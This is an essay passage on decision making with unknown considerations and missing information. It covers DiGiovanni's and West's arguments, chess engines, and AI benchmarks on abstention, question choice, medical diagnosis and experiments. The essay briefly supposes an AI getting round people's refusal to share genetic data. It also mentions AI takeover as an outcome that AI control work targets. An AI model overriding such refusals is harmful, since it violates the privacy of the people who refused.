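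The two-state example assumes that the farmer cares only about average income, that both kinds of year are equally likely, and that the farm's options are symmetric between them. Quiggin's general formula allows more than two states and unequal probabilities. If πₛ is the probability of state s and yₛ\* is the most the decision maker can earn in it, the total is Σ πₛ(1 − πₛ)yₛ\*. The formula assumes that the unaware decision maker has thought of only one state, which is state s with probability πₛ. With ten equally likely states and maximum earnings of 100 in each, the total is 90.

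Awareness can complement information rather than replace it, even though the total is constant. On the farm in the top row, thinking of drought is worth nothing by itself, but a farmer who has never thought of it would see no reason to pay for a forecast worth 50.

The value of awareness depends on what unaware people do. Quiggin considers a farmer who doesn't distinguish wet years from dry ones, and so chooses only among plans that pay the same in both. In the symmetric example this farmer already earns ȳ, so becoming aware of the difference is worth nothing until a forecast is available. Calculating such values requires the full list of states, so the unaware farmer can't use the result to decide how hard to look for missing possibilities.

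Unawareness can also make information harmful. *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness* (Galanis, 2016) shows that when people who share risks through a market are unaware of some possibilities, public information can leave all of them worse off.

### When missing considerations could reverse the answer

People can make most everyday decisions well without listing every consideration. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this is not true of decisions meant to benefit everyone, however distant in space or time. Such decisions can depend on consequences that nobody has imagined, or that people can describe only vaguely, such as "AI takes over". Each vague description covers many possible futures, some much better than others.

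DiGiovanni therefore replaces a single expected value with a set of them, one for each reasonable way of filling in the details. In his view, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value however the details are filled in. If the ranking depends on how they are filled in, the actions are incomparable.

His main example is work on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if they have the wrong goals. The table shows one version of his calculation. Both columns of values use the same changes in probability and differ only in how good a future shaped by relatively benevolent people would be.

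| Future | Change in probability | Favourable values | Unfavourable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals takes over | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| relatively benevolent people shape the future | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| relatively malevolent people shape it | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Effect of the work** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

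DiGiovanni stresses that he made up the numbers, because he thinks nobody has grounds for more precise ones. A weighted average of the two columns would give an answer, but he considers any choice of weights arbitrary.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) disputes the common reply that unknown good and bad consequences should cancel out on average. It argues that discovering one unexpected danger should change our view of what else we may have missed, which breaks the symmetry. Robi Rahman objected in a comment that we should then just update in the direction the discovery indicates. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions. For example, people who like to act may notice mainly the considerations that favour acting, while cautious people may notice mainly the dangers, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

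*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that no clear line separates decisions we understand well enough to trust a best guess from those we don't. DiGiovanni's test is whether the answer changes with arbitrary choices about the missing details. The test is reasonable in principle, but people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary. His rule is also very demanding, because two actions become incomparable if their ranking differs under even one member of the set.

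Better reasoning might not remove the problem. In his *AMA* (2026), an online question session, DiGiovanni said that enough evidence and modelling would in principle make such comparisons possible. He thought a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to make them, but might also fail if some relevant facts are permanently out of reach. He also doubted that AI forecasts accurate over a few years would be accurate enough about the far future.

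### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, replies that people are often unaware of a consideration because they haven't finished thinking. Suppose a campaigner against eating beef knows that people who give it up partly replace it with meat from smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in factory farms for each calorie they provide. Together, these facts imply that the campaign could increase the total time animals spend in factory farms, even if the campaigner hasn't worked this out, just as a digit of π is determined before anyone calculates it. Someone who points out the implication adds no evidence but gives the campaigner good reason to reconsider.

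West uses this idea to put an upper limit on the chance that more thought would reverse a choice. Let v be the current estimate of how much better action A is than action B, and let V\* be the estimate that unlimited reflection would reach. He assumes that reasoners can't predict which way further thought will move their estimates, because if they could, they should change those estimates now.

Let R be the expected sum of the squares of all future changes to the estimate. Because those changes have no predictable direction, R equals the variance of V\* around v. Cantelli's inequality, a general result about how far a quantity can fall below its average, then gives

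P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

If v = 2 and R = 1, the chance of a reversal is at most 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If v = 1 and R = 4, it is at most 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, so a reversal could still be likely. These are worst cases, and if V\* were normally distributed, the chances would be about 2% and 31%.

The same two numbers, v and R, limit how much further thought can add to the expected result. Before subtracting the resources it uses, the gain is at most (√(v² + R) − v)/2, which is about 0.12 in the case where v = 2 and 0.62 in the case where v = 1.

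Estimating R is the hard part. West argues that people usually think first of the considerations that matter most by their own standards, so later ones tend to change the estimate less. Suppose the latest consideration moved the estimate by 1, and each later one will move it half as far as the one before. The squares of the remaining changes add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. If v is 2, the chance of a reversal is then at most 1/13, or about 8%. If a later consideration unexpectedly changes the estimate a lot, the reasoner has to raise R again.

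West accepts that people can misjudge what matters. Someone choosing between two research projects would sensibly consider last which one their friend Bob finds cooler. But if Bob later becomes an influential politician, his opinion could turn out to be the most important consideration. The accuracy of the bound depends on the estimate of R. If v is 2 and a reasoner puts R at 1 when it should be 9, they will calculate a bound of 0.2 when the correct bound is 0.69.

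West and DiGiovanni also disagree about how often new considerations have reversed people's conclusions. In the *AMA*, West said that people in the effective altruism movement now mostly discuss more precise versions of ideas they already had in 2016. He recalled reading about the switch from beef to smaller animals in a 2007 post, so he thought people had misjudged a known risk in that case. DiGiovanni answered that people had known of such risks only vaguely, which he also counts as unawareness. Under his broader definition, the same history provides more evidence for his view.

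DiGiovanni's argument remains unsettled. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that a competition for critiques of it attracted 76 essays, none of which significantly changed the minds of the three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni.

### When a chess engine stops thinking

West's practical example is Stockfish, the leading chess engine. A beginner may want to capture a pawn without noticing that a pinned knight makes the move a blunder. More calculation alone reveals the mistake.

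Stockfish decides how long to search partly by how often its preferred move has changed. In West's example, the engine switched from a knight move to a bishop move in the 16th round of search, so it kept searching. It returned to the knight move in the 18th round, kept that choice through the 20th, and then played it.

A commenter, Jim Buhler, asked what would happen if the player couldn't see the opponent's pieces. West replied that Cantelli's inequality would still hold. That is correct, but the inequality would limit only the chance that more thought reverses the player's choice. Seeing a hidden queen could also reverse it, and the player couldn't work out where the queen is by thinking alone.

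Another commenter, Pedro Afonso, objected that chess engines rely on rules of thumb developed from huge numbers of games, and can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West agreed that estimates of R need some scepticism in unfamiliar situations. He also said that the analogy would be weaker if the stopping rule worked only with very precise tuning, and suggested testing engines with different settings. The rules of chess also give Stockfish a complete list of legal moves, an advantage that people trying to improve the distant future don't have.

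### Can AI propose new theories?

Sometimes the missing consideration is a theory that the available data don't yet support. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI predicts from past data, while people can form a causal theory first and then test it by experiment. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight, which people pursued despite little encouraging evidence.

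Sako and Felin make a similar case in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). They describe how Airbnb's founders faced sceptical investors and hotel experts, and had no data to show that strangers would rent each other's homes. The founders thought a ratings system could create enough trust, and experimented to find out. Sako and Felin also cite a study in which venture capital investors who used predictive software favoured startups that resembled earlier ones, although such startups were less likely to become major successes.

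Some of the evidence cited is out of date, such as the finding that people did much better than AI on ARC, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Newer models do much better on these puzzles than earlier ones did.

AI has also made discoveries. Techno-Science reports that Claude developed the arguments in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and GPT-5.5 Pro found the construction that Berker and colleagues needed for their result on the value of information. These cases refute the broad claim that a system trained on past data can't produce new knowledge. But both discoveries are mathematical, so the premises already implied them.

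A theory about the world also needs evidence. GPT-4 has proposed new instrumental variables that economists found plausible, and GPT-6 Astra has used experiments to find and repair hidden faults in simulated systems. AI can therefore suggest hypotheses and collect data to test them, although neither example is a new scientific theory on the scale of powered flight.

Felin and Holweg are right that past data can't confirm every new theory, but people have the same limit. Airbnb's founders couldn't deduce that their idea would work, so they had to try it. Stories of people who were right to ignore the evidence leave out the many who were wrong. The difference between people and AI is therefore smaller than Felin and Holweg suggest, if the AI can run experiments.

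### Which considerations thought can reach

Whether better reasoning can complete a list depends on what is missing from it.

| Missing consideration | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|
| giving up beef may mean more animals in factory farms | combining known facts |
| a moth that eats cactus may also eat native plants | thinking of the possibility, then testing the moth |
| bowls of water in hospitals help yellow fever spread | guessing the link, then observing mosquitoes and patients |
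| a continent lies west of Europe on the way to Asia | sailing there |

If known facts imply a consideration, a better reasoner could find it, so missing it is part of the computation gap. If the consideration depends on a fact that nobody has observed, a reasoner can only guess at it, but the guess is still useful because it puts the possibility on the list. For example, a French doctor who had only wondered about mosquitoes would have had a reason to check the water.

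For some considerations, nobody can tell in advance whether they follow from known facts or depend on new observations, because checking this requires thinking of the consideration first. One participant in the *AMA* gave the example of gunpowder, which people developed while looking for a way to live forever. A very careful alchemist might have foreseen that the work could lead to weapons, or foreseeing it might have required chemistry that nobody had yet observed.

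A more capable AI can reveal some past computation gaps by finding considerations that people missed in the same facts. If it stops finding them, that is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because any remaining considerations may depend on unobserved facts, or the AI may share the blind spots of the people whose writing it learned from.

### Acting with an incomplete list

A cautious decision maker can prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be. Suppose releasing the moth is worth 10 if all goes well, but there is a 10% chance of a problem nobody has thought of, which would make the total value −60. Releasing it at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average. If a trial in an enclosure lowers the total value by 1 but would reveal any such problem in time to stop, running the trial first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average.

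The trial is worthwhile if the chance of a problem is above 1 in 60. The conservationist needs only a rough idea of how often such projects go wrong and how badly. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn to recognise when they are likely to discover new possibilities, even though they can't predict what these will be.

Keeping options open is less useful if the trial would not reveal the problem, or if waiting is harmful. For example, a patient who may need a ventilator can't wait until the doctors have thought of every relevant consideration.

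Even when two options are incomparable, it may be possible to reject a third. This is part of Elliott Thornley's winning argument in the competition, as the judges' comments in *Results* explain. Suppose there are two reasonable ways of filling in the missing details. Option A is worth 10 on one and 0 on the other, option B is worth 0 and 10, and option C is worth 4 on both. Neither A nor B beats C in both cases, but tossing a coin between them is worth 5 on average in each, so there is no need to choose C. The judge who explained the argument doubted that people could reliably identify such options in practice.

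DiGiovanni doubts that caution solves the problem for decisions about the whole future, because saving money or doing more research also has distant effects that nobody can foresee. Even if thinking longer led to a plan that was clearly better than doing nothing, the plan might still be impossible to rank against what the person would have done otherwise. He allows that people can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, that don't depend on adding up every consequence.

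## Systems that seek the information they lack

The conservationist doesn't have to work out in advance what the moth will eat, because a trial in an enclosure will show it. Most of the limits described so far apply to a reasoner with a fixed information set. A system that can search, ask, measure or experiment can gain information and so make better decisions than its original information allowed. GPT-5 mini did this on BrowseComp-Plus, where extra computation improved its accuracy only when it could search. The data processing inequality still holds, because each search result or measurement is a new observation.

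Let z be what the system already knows, and let e be a source it could consult at a cost of c(e). The best net result it can expect is

maxₑ { E[maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | z, e]] − c(e) }

where one option for e is to consult nothing. The inner maximum is the choice of action, and the outer one is the choice of what to find out. Poor reasoning can therefore cause an information gap. A doctor who could order a perfect test cheaply, but doesn't think of it, lacks a fact because of a bad decision.

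To benefit from a missing fact, a system has to notice that something is missing, judge its value, choose a source, obtain the information and use it. Failing at any step can lose the whole benefit. For a doctor who already uses the patient's file perfectly, a perfect test is worth 8.8 points before costs. A system that gets each of the five steps right 90% of the time, independently, gains only 0.9⁵ × 8.8 ≈ 5.2 points. If the hospital permits the test for only half of the patients, the fourth step succeeds 50% of the time instead of 90%, and the gain falls to 2.9 points. Perfecting the other four steps would then raise it only to 4.4.

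### Noticing that something is missing

A dog's owner says that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. Nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models recognise such questions, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out a necessary detail, while others have a false premise, depend on opinion or ask about something nobody knows. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

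A model passed if it declined to answer, asked for clarification or pointed out the uncertainty. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they also abstained less in mathematics, where such training usually helps. They often invented the missing detail. Giving one of them more tokens to think with helped it solve more of the answerable problems but made it no better at recognising the unanswerable ones, and on one dataset it became worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

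Kirichenko and colleagues examined a family of models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded checkable answers, probably because this kind of training rewards definite answers to problems that always have one.

The models may detect unanswerable questions more often than their final answers show. Their reasoning expressed doubt more often than those answers did, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Telling models when to decline also helped. So developers can probably correct much of this failure by changing what they reward, without giving the models new facts. The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may already do better.

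### Choosing the right question

A system that detects missing information still has to identify what is missing. Suppose we want to know how many eggs Janet has left after eating one. The useful question is how many she had at the start. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains thousands of problems in which one more fact is enough to determine the answer. The model receives a list of possible questions and has to pick one that would supply such a fact.

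Some of the problems are school mathematics, written in words or as equations. The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person (for example, if Alice is jittery and strange, then she is stubborn) and ask whether she has some other trait. In the planning problems, the model needs the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks but doesn't know exactly how they are stacked. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of four models chose a correct question without examples or special instructions. The last column is for a simple program that searches up to ten steps deep.

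| Problems | o1-preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maths in equations | 98 | 97 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| maths in words | 91 | 85 | 91 | 87 | 100 |
| logic | 50 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 99.8 |
| planning | 42 | 47 | 8 | 24 | 94 |

The search program has no outside knowledge, so its scores show that the problems contain enough to identify the right question. The models' failures were therefore computation gaps, even though the models had to ask for information.

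Choosing which question to ask can be harder than solving the problem once the missing fact is supplied. For each of 1,150 logic problems, Gemini solved at least one completed version, but it chose the right question for only 37% of them. One likely reason is that solving a logic problem means working forwards from the facts, while finding the missing fact means working backwards from both possible answers to see which fact would decide between them.

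Choosing questions poorly wastes time. If s of n possible questions would settle the matter, picking at random without repeating takes an average of (n + 1)/(s + 1) tries to find one. That is about 6 tries for the logic problems and 18.5 for the planning problems, compared with one for a perfect reasoner.

These models are also from 2024 and early 2025. Since a simple search solves nearly all the problems, newer models that reason more thoroughly should do much better. But *QuestBench* supplies a list of questions to choose from, which a real user's problem doesn't include.

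### Diagnosis when every test has a price

Doctors have to decide what to ask without a fixed list of questions, and consider what each answer costs. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test of this skill. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

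A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only if someone asks for it specifically. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Each visit with questions costs $300, and each test costs what a US health system charges for it. A diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

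The Microsoft researchers also built MAI-DxO, a system in which a single model plays the roles of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests, and one checks for mistakes. All three versions of MAI-DxO in the table run on OpenAI's o3.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
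|---|---|---|
| physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 82% | $4,735 |
| several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

When given a budget, MAI-DxO matched o3's accuracy at less than a third of the cost. Both used the same model, so MAI-DxO saved money by choosing better questions and tests, not by having more medical knowledge. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, spent $3,431 on a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the answer with a laboratory test, spending $795 in total.

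Running the model cost about 15 cents per case, so almost any amount of extra reasoning was worthwhile if it avoided one unnecessary test. But the models still needed evidence, and the more accurate standard models generally spent more on tests. Nori and colleagues suggest that weaker models spent less because they considered too few diagnoses, and so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one.

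The comparison with physicians has limits. The 21 physicians were generalists, and they had to work without search engines, colleagues or reference books. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, although the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set. None of the patients was healthy, so the experiment can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

### What patients leave out

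The gatekeeper answers every specific question accurately and in clinical language, but real patients may not know which symptoms matter. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

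When the models received the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group.

Part of the loss came from what people left out. Suppose that 1 in 100 people with a severe headache has bleeding around the brain, but that the figure is 1 in 5 if the pain reached full strength within a minute. If someone with such sudden pain mentions only a severe headache, a model will reasonably treat the case as less urgent than it is. More reasoning about the same message wouldn't reveal how fast the pain began, but one question would. This is among the easiest missing information to get, because the person already knows the answer.

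Omissions don't explain the whole difference. Participants also failed to use correct suggestions that a model had given them during the conversation.

Some more recent models still interview less well than experts, even when they diagnose more rigorously. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The experts scored 4.25 for interview quality, which reflects how efficiently they gathered relevant information, while the best model scored 3.72. For diagnostic rigour, the best model scored 3.14 and the experts scored 2.54.

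### Experiments take time

Sometimes nobody knows the answer to a question, and the only way to find out is to run an experiment. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the chief executive of Anthropic, considers how far a very capable AI could speed this up. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. More thought may help little when a laboratory is waiting for cells to grow, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes.

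*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists his five limits: experiments take real time, some problems need data that don't exist yet, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws can't be changed. The missing data are an information gap in the strict sense, and the speed of experiments determines how quickly a system can close it.

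The If Anyone Builds It article *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that such limits exist but argues that intelligence makes experiments faster and more informative, and allows more of them to run at once. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip only to 1.2 hours, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

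Whether better choices reduce the number of experiments or only the waiting between them can be worked out for a simple case. If research takes r rounds, each with d days of experiment and t days of analysis and planning, the total time is

T = r × (d + t)

Ten rounds, each with 30 days of experiment and 10 days of thought, take 400 days. Instant thinking reduces the total to 300 days. If better choices also halve the number of rounds, it falls to 150.

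The number of experiments can fall much further. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A better method is to give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, where the first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each test then gives one digit of the effective compound's number, provided that mixing doesn't change the compounds' effects. All ten tests can run in a single round.

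No method can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because each test provides at most one bit and identifying one of 1,000 equally likely compounds takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits. Better reasoning has removed about 490 tests and all the waiting between them, but it has not shortened the time the bacteria take to grow.

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* makes the same distinction for drug trials, separating a trial's chance of success from the time it takes. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, so a company must test 22 independent drugs for a 90% chance of at least one success. If AI raised the success rate to 50%, four would be enough. That would save a lot of money and require far fewer volunteers, but a company that could afford to test all its drugs at once wouldn't get its answer any sooner.

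A clever researcher can sometimes replace a slow experiment with a quick one. The Wright brothers tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, much faster than they could have built 200 aircraft. But a substitute can mislead. As News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence* recounts, the Wrights' better-funded rival Samuel Langley also worked from models, and his full-sized machine fell into the Potomac because the design didn't scale up. The only sure way to check that a substitute is good enough is to run the slow experiment at least a few times.

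AI systems have begun to direct laboratory research. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Robin*. Its agents read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed drugs and a way to test them on cells. People ran the experiments, the system analysed the results and suggested what to try next, and a later round pointed to ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. This shows that AI can do much of the analysis and planning between experiments. The study didn't compare the system with scientists working on the same problem, so we can't tell whether it needed fewer experiments than they would have.

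AI systems are still weak at choosing experiments in some settings, as GPT-6 Astra was in the simulated production systems. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in open-ended AI research.

### What sets the pace

Nature sets only part of the time an experiment takes. A clinical trial also needs approval, funding and volunteers. Suppose a trial takes six years, two for observing patients and four for everything else. A more capable AI can't make the patients' disease progress faster, but a hospital or regulator could shorten the other four years.

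Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of progress in its capabilities will. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove these obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In their view, analysts should start by recognising that trials are slow, then ask how to make them faster, for example by replacing some tests on people with computer simulations.

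If nobody has observed how a new kind of drug affects the liver, a simulation can only extrapolate from other drugs. But where existing knowledge is good enough, requiring a trial wastes years gathering information that a computation could have provided.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution took a similar position in 2024, expecting slower progress than Amodei because human failings and legal constraints matter more than he thinks. On the other side, a commenter quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argued that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. Both are judgements about the future, and neither side has measured how much of the delay in a typical field a more capable system could remove.

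### Permission and facts about the future

Sometimes the information exists and would be easy to copy, but the system has no right to it. Genetic records of a patient's relatives might settle a diagnosis, yet the relatives can refuse to share them. A more capable AI could explain the benefit more clearly, or find a less intrusive test that answers the same question. It could also get better at getting round the refusal, which would improve the diagnosis but harm the relatives. The value of information measures only what the decision maker gains, so a system that maximised it would treat privacy as having no value unless someone also counted the harm to others.

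Permission also affects what people will reveal. A patient who expects an insurer to see the conversation may leave out the most important symptom, just as a factory manager may hide an idle machine.

Other facts can't be obtained because they lie in the future. Sometimes a commitment can replace a forecast. A café unsure whether a new dish will sell can take advance orders, and a company unsure what steel will cost next year can agree on a price now. No commitment could have replaced a forecast of the death of the girl's father in the Fragile Families study. Her school could only have checked on her again later and offered help then.
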